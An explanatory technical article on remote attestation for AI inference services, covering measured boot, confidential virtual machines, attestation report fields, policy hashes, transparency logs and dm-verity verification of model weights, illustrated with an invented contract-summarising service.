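# Remote attestation of AI deployments: proving which model, code and settings are running

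## How trusted hardware reports which software is running

Remote attestation is a way for one computer to give another evidence of the software it has loaded. Protected hardware in the first machine records a fingerprint of the software and signs the record with a key that the machine's operator cannot extract. The second machine checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected one. The method also has uses outside AI. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference model by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2023, gives the example of a bank whose systems will not transact with a machine in an unknown state.

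The same need is more acute for AI services. A company that sells access to a language model may say that its service runs one fixed model, keeps no memory between conversations and has no tools for acting on the outside world. Such limits on a deployed service are called operational bounds. A customer, an auditor or a regulator sees only the replies. A service that copies every prompt into a database can return the same replies as one that stores nothing, and a tester may never ask the question that would trigger a hidden web-browsing tool. The operator's own documents add little, since the operator writes them. In *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Bursell demonstrates the problem by asking a man in the audience to run a program inside protected hardware. The man says he has done so, but his answer is worthless because Bursell wanted the protection in case the man couldn't be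 trusted. Attestation replaces that answer with a signature from the hardware.

### Hashes, signatures and certificate chains

A cryptographic hash function turns a file into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits whether the file is a one-line script or several hundred gigabytes of model weights. The same file always produces the same hash, changing a single bit produces an entirely different one, and nobody knows a feasible way to create a different file with the same hash. Anyone who knows the hash of the approved software can therefore recognise that software on any machine. A hash recorded by the hardware, or by software that has already been measured, is called a measurement.

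A digital signature uses a pair of linked keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the matching private key signed exactly that message. The check does not show who holds the private key, so an operator could generate a key pair on a laptop and sign any measurement it liked. As Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, without further evidence a checker knows only that some key signed the hash.

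Certificates let a checker confirm that the key used to sign a report belongs to a genuine processor. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given holder, and certificates can form a chain in which each key certifies the next. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) describes the chain for AMD's server processors. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate AMD key, the intermediate key certifies a key unique to one processor, and the processor's key signs the report. The checker needs only AMD's root key in advance. As long as the chip keeps its key secret, even an operator who owns the processor cannot use that key to sign a false report.

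### Measured boot

A server runs several layers of software before any model answers a prompt. According to Gloria Z, the processor first executes code from read-only memory (ROM) on the chip at power-on. The ROM code starts the firmware, which sets up memory and devices and then starts the bootloader. The bootloader finds the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel starts the applications. In an AI service, the most important application is the inference engine, such as vLLM, which loads the weights and turns prompts into outputs. Every layer controls the ones that start after it, so a tampered bootloader can start a tampered kernel, which can make the inference engine do anything.

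Measured boot leaves a trace of such tampering. Each stage computes the hash of the next stage before starting it and sends the hash to a protected register. On an ordinary server the register sits in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component, often a separate chip, that stores measurements and keys. Osborn and Challener (2013) describe the property that makes the scheme work: software cannot set the register to a value of its choosing. It can only ask the TPM to extend it, and the TPM then computes

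R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(component))

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The register returns to a known starting value when the machine restarts. It can absorb any number of measurements without growing, and its final value depends on every one of them and on their order.

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this simplified example uses two-digit numbers for every measurement and register value. The hardware extends the register by joining its old value and the new measurement into a four-digit number and keeping the remainder after division by 97. The approved firmware has the measurement 31, the bootloader 58 and the kernel 12, and the register starts at 00. Extending it with the firmware's measurement gives 0031, which leaves a remainder of 31. The bootloader's then gives 3158, which leaves 54, and the kernel's gives 5412, which leaves 77.

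| Start-up | Measurements in order | Register after each step |
|---|---|---|
| Approved software | 31, 58, 12 | 31, 54, **77** |
| Altered bootloader | 31, 59, 12 | 31, 55, **80** |
| Kernel measured before bootloader | 31, 12, 58 | 31, 08, **82** |

A checker who expects 77 catches both faults. The toy example also shows why the real rule needs a strong hash. After the altered bootloader is measured, the register holds 55, and an attacker can bring it back to 77 by sending 09 as the kernel's measurement, because 5509 leaves a remainder of 77. With SHA-256, finding such a value would take roughly 2^256 attempts.

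The firmware measures the bootloader before the bootloader runs. A malicious bootloader may then send a false hash for the kernel, but its own measurement is already in the register, and no later step can remove it. Arthur and Challener's *Platform Configuration Registers* gives this as the purpose of using a one-way hash.

Nothing measures the component that makes the first measurement in the chain. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023), the industry standard for how PC firmware uses a TPM, treats this component as "implicitly trusted" and allows the manufacturer to vouch for it in a certificate. It also forbids resetting the TPM without resetting the whole machine. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled a running system could clear the TPM's registers, replay the measurements of a clean start-up and present the result as genuine.

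If a checker expects a final register value of 77 and receives 80, it cannot tell from the number alone which component changed. The firmware therefore also keeps a log of each measured item. Software can alter this log because it is stored in ordinary memory, but the checker can run the entries through the extend rule and compare the result with the signed register. If the two agree, the log matches what the TPM received. Such logs can cover settings as well as programs. On Linux, systemd, a widely used set of start-up components, measures its bootloader's configuration file. It also measures a user-specified kernel command line (the text options that the kernel receives at start) before the kernel runs with it. This is a useful precedent for AI services, where one option can switch on a feature without any change to the code.

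Measured boot, which is often confused with secure boot, records a hash of each stage and lets startup continue. As Slim Bootloader's *Boot Guard* explains, the checking happens after the system has come up. Under secure boot, each stage checks the digital signature on the next and refuses to run code without a valid one. Juniper, the network-equipment maker, notes that because measured boot doesn't block code based on what it records, it can cover far more, including which device the machine started from and the contents of the loader's configuration file.

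Secure boot and measured boot give different assurance about an AI service. Secure boot allows any software that the holder of the signing key has approved. An operator that holds the key can sign one version of its software that stores prompts and another that does not. Both will start, and a remote customer can't tell from secure boot which is running. Measured boot would also let either version run, but it would leave a different value in the register for each. A machine can use secure boot and measured boot together. Readers should not infer much from either name alone, and *What measured boot and trusted boot means for Linux* makes the same complaint about "secure boot" and "trusted boot". The user of a machine that belongs to someone else depends on the owner both to measure correctly and to have built a trustworthy system.

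### From the TPM to the confidential virtual machine

A TPM can sign its register values as evidence for a remote checker, but by itself it protects an AI customer poorly. Birkholz and colleagues note that a TPM collects nothing on its own and depends on another component to feed it measurements. Its registers also describe the operator's whole machine, which on a cloud server includes the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines. In a standard set-up, the hypervisor manages the memory of every virtual machine and can read it. A customer who relies on the TPM must therefore trust the firmware, the hypervisor, the host operating system and the administrators who control them. This makes for a very large trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold.

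A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The operator should be unable to read or alter its memory, and the TEE can report what was loaded into it at the start. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists three properties: even the operating system's kernel cannot access the memory, debugging features such as breakpoints and traces do not work inside, and the environment can produce a signed proof of the code it is running. TEEs usually protect the memory by encrypting data as it leaves the processor. The hypervisor still allocates memory and passes data along, but it handles only ciphertext, and the encryption keys stay in registers that no software can read.

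Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) applies this protection to a single process. SGX had tight memory limits and needed specially written software, so it is poorly suited to inference engines. In a confidential virtual machine, the protection covers the whole machine, including its operating system, so ordinary software can run inside with few changes. The two main technologies for this are AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). The first version of AMD's SEV, in 2017, encrypted memory. An extension called SEV-ES also hid the contents of the processor's registers. SEV-SNP, which reached the market with the EPYC processors of 2021, added protection against a hypervisor that tampers with memory.

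Under the SEV-SNP threat model, as Powell describes it, the cloud provider might run a malicious hypervisor, attach malicious devices, misconfigure the platform or start the virtual machine from an altered image. AMD's design is meant to require trust in the provider only for availability, since a provider can always refuse to start the machine.

The provider's hypervisor even does the loading. It passes the virtual machine's initial memory to a separate security processor on the AMD chip, page by page, and for each page the security processor updates a running hash, which in slightly simplified form is

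LD_new = H(LD_old ‖ page ‖ metadata)

This is the extend rule of measured boot, applied to memory pages instead of boot stages. The final value is the launch measurement, and it changes if the hypervisor slips in a different page. Owners can also supply a signed block containing the expected launch measurement, in which case the firmware aborts the launch if the actual measurement differs.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic list AWS's Nitro System beside SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP as a hardware technology for isolation, and many writers call a Nitro enclave, Amazon's isolated virtual machine, a TEE. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, treats Nitro Enclaves separately because, although they support attestation in the same way, they rely on the hypervisor. Amazon's hypervisor is part of the trusted computing base, whereas SEV-SNP treats the hypervisor as a possible attacker. A Nitro enclave can therefore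 give useful evidence to a customer who distrusts an AI company renting machines from Amazon, but much less to one who distrusts Amazon, which supplies the hypervisor that enforces the isolation.

All of this concerns the central processor. Large models do most of their computing on graphics processors (GPUs), which need attestation of their own.

### What an attestation report contains

An attestation report is a signed statement from the hardware about a TEE. Reports from different makers follow the same pattern, but the details differ. For example, the launch measurement field is called MRTD in Intel's TDX, MRENCLAVE in SGX, and MEASUREMENT in AMD's SEV-SNP. The main fields of an SEV-SNP report are:

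| Field | Contents | Use to a checker |
|---|---|---|
| MEASUREMENT | Launch measurement of the virtual machine's initial memory | Shows whether the hypervisor loaded the expected image |
| POLICY | Restrictions on the virtual machine, for example on debugging commands | Shows whether the operator could look inside through a debugging interface |
| PLATFORM_INFO | Machine settings, such as whole-memory encryption and simultaneous multithreading | Shows whether the host meets the checker's requirements |
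| Four version fields (names ending in TCB) | Security version numbers of the chip's firmware and microcode | Shows whether fixes for known flaws are in place |
| CHIP_ID | Identifier of the individual processor | Helps find the certificate for the signing key |
| FAMILY_ID, IMAGE_ID, GUEST_SVN | Labels and a version number for the image | Identifies the intended release |
| ID_KEY_DIGEST, AUTHOR_KEY_DIGEST | Hashes of the image owner's public keys | Identifies who approved the image |
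| HOST_DATA | A value that the host supplies at launch | Can hold the hash of a configuration |
| REPORT_DATA | 64 bytes that the virtual machine itself supplies | Ties the report to a key or a challenge |

Several version numbers appear because firmware changes during a machine's life. The current version may be provisional, meaning the operator can still roll back to an earlier one. Powell marks the current version number as informational and directs the checker to the committed version. The chip will not roll back to any version earlier than the committed one.

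A report proves that a virtual machine with a certain measurement exists on a genuine AMD chip, but a customer also needs to know that their connection ends in that virtual machine and not in another one. The REPORT_DATA field makes this possible. The software inside the virtual machine generates a key pair, places the hash of the public key in REPORT_DATA and requests a report from the chip. The chip copies those 64 bytes into the report without interpreting them, then signs the whole report. Only a holder of the matching private key can read what the customer then encrypts to that public key. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* documents a product that includes both the virtual machine's public key for encrypted connections and a random number from the customer in the hash. The random number guards against the reuse of old reports.

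The virtual machine and the security processor have shared a key since launch, and they use it to encrypt the request for a report and the reply. Both messages pass through the untrusted hypervisor, which can block them but cannot rewrite them. The key that signs the report never passes through the hypervisor. The security processor derives it by combining a secret unique to the chip with the firmware version numbers.

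### Who produces the evidence and who judges it

The IETF's RATS architecture names the parties in this exchange, and most recent work on attestation uses its terms. Birkholz and colleagues define each role by what it produces and consumes.

- The **attester** produces evidence about itself. In an AI service this is the confidential virtual machine together with the hardware that measures it and signs the report.
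- The **endorser** vouches that the attester can measure and sign correctly. This is normally the chip maker, through its certificates.
- The **reference value provider** supplies reference values, the measurements that a checker should see if the approved software is running. For an AI service this will usually be the software's developer, who may also be the operator.
- The **verifier** checks the evidence against the endorsements and reference values, under a stated policy, and issues a result.
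- The **relying party** decides what to do with the result, for example whether to send a confidential prompt.

One organisation or app can hold several roles. An app on a customer's phone may act as both verifier and relying party, and AMD may supply reference values for its own firmware as well as endorse its chips. Some combinations are less trustworthy. For example, if the operator of an AI service also runs the verifier, the customer has to take the operator's word that the check succeeded.

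The architecture allows two routes for the evidence. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a result and shows that result to any number of relying parties. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and forwards it to a verifier it chooses. Wary customers have reason to prefer the background-check model, or to run their own verifier. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) warns that a verifier whose results go into a log that nobody reads does nothing for security; in either model, some privilege, such as access to data or to a decryption key, must depend on the result.

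### Launch state and meaning

The launch measurement in the basic report covers the contents of memory at the moment the virtual machine starts. The MEASUREMENT field keeps the same value as the machine runs its kernel, opens files and perhaps fetches weights and programs over the network. According to Gloria Z, a compromised kernel could modify programs, swap shared libraries or alter configuration files after launch. Even without an attack, a program in the launch image may never run. For example, a safety filter can remain unchanged in measured memory while prompts bypass it. Designers extend the coverage with runtime registers, which accept further measurements after launch, and with configuration fields such as HOST_DATA. In both cases, the extra evidence is only as reliable as the measured software that records or enforces it.

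A hash identifies software without describing what it does. Imamura, who credits this point to a 2004 paper by Sadeghi and Stüble, applies it to different kinds of program. If the source code is public and the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone can compile the source into an identical binary, a verifier can compute the reference value and read the code. If only the binary is public, the verifier can still compute the value and study the binary. If the program is secret, as inference software and model weights at large AI companies usually are, the verifier can establish that "something with this digest" is running but must rely on the developer's word for everything else. An inference engine that stores every prompt has a valid launch measurement, and the chip will sign a report on it just as it would for an engine that stores nothing. Someone therefore has to examine the software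 itself before the report can serve as evidence for "no memory" or "no tools".

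## Turning a service's claimed limits into a measured image

An operator has to state its claims precisely before any measurement can support them. The rest of the discussion follows one invented service, which summarises contracts for law firms. Its operator makes these claims:

- The service runs a single open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights for download), 140 GB in size, at a named version.
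- It uses one release of the vLLM inference engine, with fixed launch flags and a fixed system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every contract.
- It keeps no memory between requests, gives the model no tools and opens no outbound network connections.

Even "a named version" is ambiguous, because developers can change the files behind a model's name on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. To specify the exact weights, the operator needs to give a commit hash, which identifies one exact state of those files. "No memory" is even vaguer, since it could mean that the service deletes each contract after an hour or that it never writes one to disk. The operator should write down which.

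### What decides the service's behaviour

A provider can use the right weights and still not deliver the service it claims. Tinfoil (2026), which sells attested inference, worries about providers that silently quantise a model (store its weights at lower precision to save memory) or, when traffic is heavy, shrink its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. If the contract summariser's window shrank, the model might not receive the last schedules of a long agreement, but the summary would still read well.

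Outside tests cannot show which layer of a service produced an answer. Camargo (2026) proves this in *The Invisible Editorial Layer* for software that adjusts the model's word probabilities before the engine picks a word. Suppose a model describing a clause's risk gives "low" a probability of 0.8 and "high" 0.2, and the operator wants 0.5 for each. The software adds log(Q/P) to the model's raw score for each word, where P is the original probability and Q is the wanted one. This multiplies the probabilities by 0.625 and 2.5. The service now answers exactly as it would with a different model that gives each word 0.5 without adjustment. This method works for any target probabilities, provided the original model gives every wanted word a probability above zero.

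A customer with a copy of the open weights could notice that the service departs from the published model, but couldn't tell whether the cause was steering, a different prompt or altered weights. Camargo offers no evidence that any major provider steers answers in this way. But the proof means that an inventory for attestation has to cover every layer, because testing won't identify a layer the operator left out.

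| Item | Where it usually lives | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A separate disk, read after start-up | A hash of the disk's contents, and the code that checks it |
| Adapters (small add-on weight files) | Beside the weights, or sent to the engine while it runs | Base and adapter together, and the setting that blocks later loading |
| Quantisation | In the weight files, or applied by the engine on loading | The files and the engine's quantisation flag |
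| Tokenizer (splits text into the units the model reads) | Small files beside the weights | The same disk contents as the weights |
| Inference engine | A container image or the system disk | The whole image, including libraries |
| Launch flags | A start-up script or container specification | The complete list |
| Environment variables (named settings that a program reads from its surroundings) | The container specification | The complete list, and a rule that rejects extras |
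| System prompt | A text file, or the program that builds requests | The text and the program that inserts it |
| Sampling settings (how the engine picks among likely words) | The model's defaults, flags or the request itself | The defaults, and the code that handles values in requests |
| Context length | An engine flag | The flag, and the code that handles contracts over the limit |
| Filters | A separate program before or after the engine | The program, its rules and the routing through it |
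| Tool list | The program around the engine, or the request | The program, and its handling of tools named in requests |
| Disks | The host attaches them; the guest mounts them | The permitted mounts, and whether each is read-only |
| Network | The guest's interfaces and firewall | The rules and the program that loads them |

A request to vLLM's standard chat interface can include its own temperature (a sampling setting), system prompt and list of tools, so measuring the defaults achieves little if an unmeasured web page in front of the service can add these values. The contract summariser therefore needs a measured gateway, a small program that accepts only the contract and builds the rest of the request itself.

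Adapters need similar care because one of a few hundred megabytes can change how 140 GB of unaltered weights behave. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that computes a single digest covering both the base model and its adapter, once, at start-up. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a system for an adapter whose owner and user distrust each other. The owner and user both approve a specific pair of base model and adapter, and the system ties their approvals to the objects it has loaded into memory.

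Environment variables are easy to forget. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) built an attested vLLM service and set `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1` so that other requests in the same batch could not alter a request's numerical results. They also gave each user a separate "cache salt", a value that stops vLLM from reusing one user's stored intermediate results for another, which would leak information between them. A hash of the engine's code would not show whether either precaution was in place.

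Hashing can also go wrong. Gloria Z warns that if a scheme does not specify the order of the values, or checks them too early in loading (before quantisation, for instance), two quite different models may share a hash without anyone breaking the hash function.

### Binding settings in the launch measurement

A cloud provider's standard evidence covers little of this inventory. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) distinguishes four levels of attestation, from the processor alone up to the applications, and reports that basic deployments focus mostly on the lower two. The operator has to bind everything else to the evidence through the launch measurement, an attestation report field that holds a policy hash, or a runtime register.

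The launch measurement is the simplest place to capture a service's claimed limits. In the SEV-SNP set-up that Edgeless Systems documents in *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, it covers the kernel, the kernel command line and the initial disk, a small file system that loads into memory with the kernel and holds the first programs to run. Arko and Asad (2026) point out in *Kettle* that if the command line were not measured, the host could change security features, mount options or even the first program to run.

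A command line is short, but a hash fits on it. Tinfoil puts the root hash of the model's disk there, a 32-byte value that commits to all 140 GB, and the measured kernel refuses any data that does not match. A configuration file can work the same way. Gloria Z describes Tinfoil's arrangement: the command line commits to the file, and a boot program on the initial disk runs first and enforces what the file requires. For the contract summariser the file might look like this, with shortened hashes:

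```
weights_commit:  7be1…
weights_root:    9f3c…
engine_image:    41ab…
engine_args:     --max-model-len 65536
environment:     VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1
system_prompt:   c07d…
outbound:        none
tools:           none
```

Changing any line changes the file's hash, which changes the command line and therefore the launch measurement. But the line `tools: none` has an effect only if measured code reads it and acts on it, so a reviewer has to read the boot program as well as the file.

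The launch measurement covers different things on different clouds. On Google's TDX machines, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents*, MRTD (TDX's launch measurement) covers only the virtual firmware. Measurements of the kernel and its command line go into a runtime register, RTMR[2]. On those machines, a verifier that checked only MRTD would accept any command line, and with it any configuration file. Intel notes that the measurable parts of a TDX machine's start-up vary by platform, so the operator has to publish reference values for each cloud it uses.

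### Binding settings through a policy hash

Many operators package each program and its files as a container and use Kubernetes, a widely used scheduling system, to start the containers. Confidential Containers is an open-source project that runs them inside a confidential virtual machine. Kubernetes stays outside that virtual machine and sends instructions to an agent inside it, for example to start a particular container or set an environment variable. The operator of the host can forge these instructions, so the agent needs a policy listing which ones it may accept.

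Edgeless Systems' *Policies* explains how Contrast, the company's product, ties such a policy to the hardware's report:

1. A tool reads the operator's description of the service and generates a policy containing the hash of each container image and the permitted arguments and environment variables.
2. At launch, the host hashes the document that contains the policy and places the result in HOST_DATA on SEV-SNP or MR_CONFIG_ID on TDX. The field cannot change afterwards.
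3. A measured program inside the virtual machine hashes the document it received and compares the result with the field. Only if they match does the agent get the policy.

An untrusted host can be allowed to fill in the field because two checks guard against a substituted policy. If the host supplies a permissive policy and its true hash, the machine starts, but the report contains a hash that the verifier does not expect. If the host supplies the expected hash with a different policy, the comparison inside the machine fails and the agent never receives the false policy. Both checks depend on the program that makes the comparison, so Imamura has the verifier check the launch measurement first, then the policy hash, then the image hashes within the policy.

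On TDX, a verifier also has to know which field holds the workload's settings, because the launcher chooses the 48 bytes in both MR_CONFIG_ID and MROWNERCONFIG. Linux kernel documentation describes MR_CONFIG_ID as typically for the configuration of the operating system or runtime, and MROWNERCONFIG as the field for workload-specific settings. Contrast, however, puts its workload policy in MR_CONFIG_ID.

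A correct Contrast policy fixes each program's arguments and blocks additional environment variables and processes. However, Edgeless Systems documents that the host can still leave out whole containers or drop environment variables that the policy expects, and that the policy does not check the contents of volumes other than the container's own root disk. If the contract summariser's filter ran in its own container, the host could omit it without changing the attestation report. The host could also drop `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1` without being detected. The remedy is to have measured code inside the engine's container refuse to start if the filter or the variable is missing, and to keep the system prompt in the image instead of on a mounted volume.

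The policy hash suits operators that run many services on one base image. *Measurement and Attestation Schemes for Container Sandboxes* (Kulke, 2025) explains that the design separates the policy from the virtual machine image because images are generic and policies are specific to a workload. If the configuration were part of each launch measurement, an operator with two hardware platforms, three current releases of the base image and four configurations would need 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 launch measurements. With the configuration in its own field, the operator needs six launch measurements and four policy hashes. The verifier should still specify which pairs of image and policy it accepts, or a host could combine the oldest image with the newest policy.

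### Binding settings in a runtime register

Some services load files that nobody can list at launch. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) records these files as the service loads them. *IMA and EVM Concepts* describes how the kernel compares each file access with a set of rules and, where a rule applies, hashes the file, adds an entry to a log and extends a register. The verifier replays the log against the signed register, as it would a boot log, and then decides whether to accept the entries. Imamura notes that the verifier can accept a set of hashes for one program, covering a range of versions, and refuse versions with known flaws.

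IMA was designed around a TPM, and confidential virtual machines do not always have a suitable register. TDX has four runtime registers. Intel's *Runtime Integrity Measurement and Attestation in a Trust Domain* shows how to make IMA extend one of them, but this requires kernel changes that Intel cautions might never enter the standard Linux source. In June 2025 kernel developers were still arguing over a similar proposal, *IMA Root of Trust (RoT) Framework*. Bottomley (2025) objected that it duplicated an existing Linux interface for confidential machines. On SEV-SNP the usual substitute is a virtual TPM, which is software that runs at a more privileged level inside the guest and is part of the trusted computing base.

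The method also has gaps that matter for an AI service. IMA hashes a file when a program first opens it and does not detect later changes to the copy in memory. Because it hashes files, a flag passed to the engine at start-up leaves no entry unless it is set in a script that the rules cover. Intel considers the built-in rule sets too coarse for specific uses. One set measures every program that runs and every file that the root account reads, so the verifier has a long list to check.

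Timing is also a problem, because a signed register describes only what the machine had loaded when the hardware signed it. If the operator starts a new program a minute later, only the next report will show it. A setting that measured code enforces from launch does not have this problem.

A runtime register can be used without IMA. The Linux patch series *tsm: Unified Measurement Register ABI for TVMs* (2025) gives the example of a launcher that extends a container image's measurement into a register just before running it. This would suit an operator that has to swap models without restarting the machine. The contract summariser's operator knows every item in the inventory before launch, so the service should use the launch measurement, or a policy hash if it runs on Kubernetes. It should read runtime registers only where the cloud already puts part of the boot chain in them.

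### Claims of presence and claims of absence

The operator's statements about the model, engine and prompt are claims that something is present. To support such a claim, the verifier needs a matching hash and evidence that the measured code uses the hashed file. For example, a correct prompt file proves little if the gateway reads its instructions from somewhere else.

A service may claim "no memory", "no tools" or "no outbound connections". A verifier can't hash a missing feature, so it has to establish that the measured code provides no way to use that feature and that nothing unmeasured can add one.

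A service may claim that its model has no tools. A language model only produces text, so a tool works only if some program reads that text, recognises a request such as a web search, carries it out and returns the result to the model. A reviewer therefore looks for such a program in everything that handles the model's output. This is feasible for small programs and much harder for large ones. Shiina and colleagues wrote a checker that searches code handling private data for any unauthorised write to a file, a network connection or another outside location. They ran it on 184 lines of their own code, but following the calls into libraries meant inspecting 41,622 statements in the compiler's intermediate form, which took about 457 seconds. The code passed, but the checker did not examine vLLM's code, which they trust to keep its communication inside the service.

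They also point out that a confidential virtual machine does not by itself restrict network traffic or writes to disk. So it would be unwise to base the contract summariser's "no outbound connections" claim on a reading of vLLM's source. A short set of measured firewall rules that vLLM has no permission to change is easier to review and holds even if the engine behaves unexpectedly.

Reviewers then have to look for ways to add a feature after launch. A remote login, a command shell or a package manager would let an administrator install a tool without changing the machine's launch measurement. Gloria Z recommends an image that contains only the kernel, the first start-up program and the application. For container systems, Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* tells customers not to use the default agent policy in production, and at the very least to disable `ExecProcessRequest`, which could let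 a cluster administrator run commands and reach sensitive data. Unmeasured settings are just as dangerous, as Trail of Bits found when it audited WhatsApp's attested AI system.

One way to find gaps in the measurement is to go through the inventory, imagine the operator changing each item, and ask which field of the report would differ. Adding a flag that turns on tool use changes the configuration file and therefore the launch measurement. Attaching a disk with an extra software library changes no field, so the library can get in undetected unless the boot program refuses disks that the configuration file does not list. If the operator forgets to measure the tokenizer, the claim about the tokenizer fails, but the claim about the engine's version still holds. A forgotten disk can undo all three claims of absence, because the library on it could store contracts, run tools and, if it gains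 enough privilege to rewrite the firewall, open connections.

### From source code to reference value

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes attested relays for AI requests and treats a measurement as known-good only if it traces back to audited, reproducibly built source. With a reproducible build, the contract summariser's customers don't have to trust that the operator or its build machines compiled the code that reviewers read.

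To make a build reproducible, the builder has to pin the source, every dependency, the compiler and the build instructions, then remove whatever varies between runs. Arko and Asad list the common causes of variation: compilers that embed the time, parallel builds that finish in a different order, linkers that record full file paths, and archive tools that order files inconsistently. A single such component anywhere in the dependency tree keeps the builds from matching. Nix, a package manager popular for this purpose, fixes the inputs and the environment but does not guarantee identical output, because a pinned compiler can still insert a timestamp.

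Model weights are easier because they aren't compiled. Tinfoil's packaging tool downloads the files at a given commit, checks them against Hugging Face's checksums, arranges the directory in a standard way and computes the root hash. Anyone can repeat this for a public model. Tinfoil reports that it takes about four minutes for a 183 GB model, so the 140 GB model should take a similar time.

If a build is not reproducible, the operator can use a trusted build service. GitHub Actions, for example, can fetch a named commit, build it on GitHub's machines and sign a statement that connects the commit to the hash of the output. The customer then trusts GitHub and the security of the build run instead of the operator. This is an improvement, but an attacker who controls the build machine can still insert code during compilation without changing the source repository. Attestable builds reduce this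 risk by running the build inside a TEE.

### Publishing releases in a log

If the operator sends reference values to verifiers privately, it can build a version of the service that copies one law firm's contracts and send that firm the matching value, so that every check succeeds. A transparency log, a public record to which the operator can only add, prevents the operator from doing this secretly if the customer's software rejects any measurement that is not in the log. The operator can still publish the malicious version, but competitors, auditors and other customers can then find it.

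Logs typically store their entries in a tree of hashes, so altering or deleting an old entry changes the root. Shiina and colleagues describe two attacks that this doesn't prevent. In a split view, the log's operator shows different histories to different readers. In a rollback, the operator presents an old history that was once valid, perhaps from before it published an embarrassing release. Readers can detect both attacks by comparing the histories they have seen, or they can rely on independent witnesses. The log gives no protection if nobody compares histories or examines new entries.

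For the contract summariser, each entry should contain the expected launch measurement on each platform, the configuration file, the source commit and the build evidence. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) proposes something similar for a public agency that scores grant applications with a language model. When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a manifest containing the hashes of the approved model, scoring rubric, prompt template and runtime, and publishes the manifest in a log so that it cannot later change what counted as approved. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest if the agency also maintains the manifest, and would prefer an independent body to hold it. The same objection applies to an AI company that decides alone which of its releases count as having "no tools".

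### Exact hashes or signed versions

Services change often. A kernel patch alters the launch measurement. On SEV-SNP, changing the number of virtual processors also alters it, because the hardware hashes each processor's starting state. A customer that accepts only exact hashes has to update its list with every release. If it updates the list late, it rejects the patched machine and still accepts the vulnerable one.

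A signed version policy avoids this. The developer signs each release with a version number, and the verifier accepts any validly signed release at or above a minimum version. Arko and Asad describe a mixed form for their build system. The verifier keeps a list of measurements, one per signed release and platform, and sets the rule as "version v or later" with a minimum firmware level. Raising the minimum version excludes every older release at once, which is useful after someone finds a flaw.

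This has the same weakness as secure boot. Whoever holds the signing key decides what passes, so "or later" includes releases that nobody outside has reviewed. That may do little harm if the claim is that something is present, since a customer rarely minds a newer kernel. But if the claim is that a feature is absent, a single update can add it, and the review that supported the claim covered the previous code.

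The contract summariser's operator should therefore treat the items differently. Customers should require exact hashes for the weights, engine, flags and prompt, because the service's claims name them, and for the firewall rules and gateway, because they support the claims of absence. A minimum version is enough for the processor's firmware, because the main concern there is missing security fixes. Kernel patches need a rule between these two, because they arrive too often for each law firm to review, yet the kernel enforces the firewall. A customer could accept them under a signed version policy, but only if each release has a reproducible build, appears in the log and has passed review by an auditor the customer trusts.

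## Proving which model weights are loaded

The contract summariser's 140 GB of weights are by far its largest part, but the launch measurement does not cover them because the inference engine reads them from a disk after launch. The host owns that disk and can change its contents before the engine reads them, or between two reads of the same file.

An attestation report can support a claim about weights that the machine has not yet read if the machine measures two small things at launch: the hash of the expected weights, and the code that will compare the disk with that hash. This works because the measured code will refuse any other data. Tinfoil takes this approach with Modelwrap, its open-source packaging tool.

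### Modelwrap and dm-verity

Once Modelwrap has downloaded and arranged a model's files, the process has four steps:

1. Modelwrap packs the files into one read-only disk image. It uses EROFS, a Linux file system for data that never changes.
2. A standard Linux utility divides the image into 4 KB blocks, hashes each block and builds a tree of hashes above them. The top of the tree gives a single 32-byte root hash.
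3. The operator puts the root hash on the kernel command line, which the launch measurement covers.
4. When vLLM reads the weights, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity intercepts every read. It hashes the block and follows the tree up to the root. If the hashes agree, vLLM receives the data, and if they don't, it receives a read error.

vLLM needs no changes for this, so the operator can run the public release and reviewers don't have to study a modified copy. The mechanism is also well tried: Android phones have used it since 2013 to detect tampering with their system software.

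The contract summariser's 140 GB image contains about 34 million blocks of 4,096 bytes. Each hash takes 32 bytes, so one block of the tree holds 128 hashes, and each level is about 128 times smaller than the one below it.

| Level | Number of 4 KB blocks |
|---|---|
| Weights | 34,179,688 |
| Tree level 1 | 267,029 |
| Tree level 2 | 2,087 |
| Tree level 3 | 17 |
| Tree level 4 | 1 |

The four tree levels add 269,134 blocks, or 1.1 GB, which is about 0.8% of the image. Tinfoil measured the same proportion on real models. The root hash is the hash of the single block at level 4.

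If the host changes one bit of the weights, the hash of that block no longer matches its entry at level 1. If the host changes the entry too, the level 1 block no longer matches its entry at level 2, and so on up to the root hash, which the host can't change without changing the launch measurement. To check one block from scratch, the kernel computes five hashes, one for the block and one for each tree level. With a single hash over the whole file, the machine would have to read all 140 GB to get the same assurance, and the host could still alter the disk afterwards.

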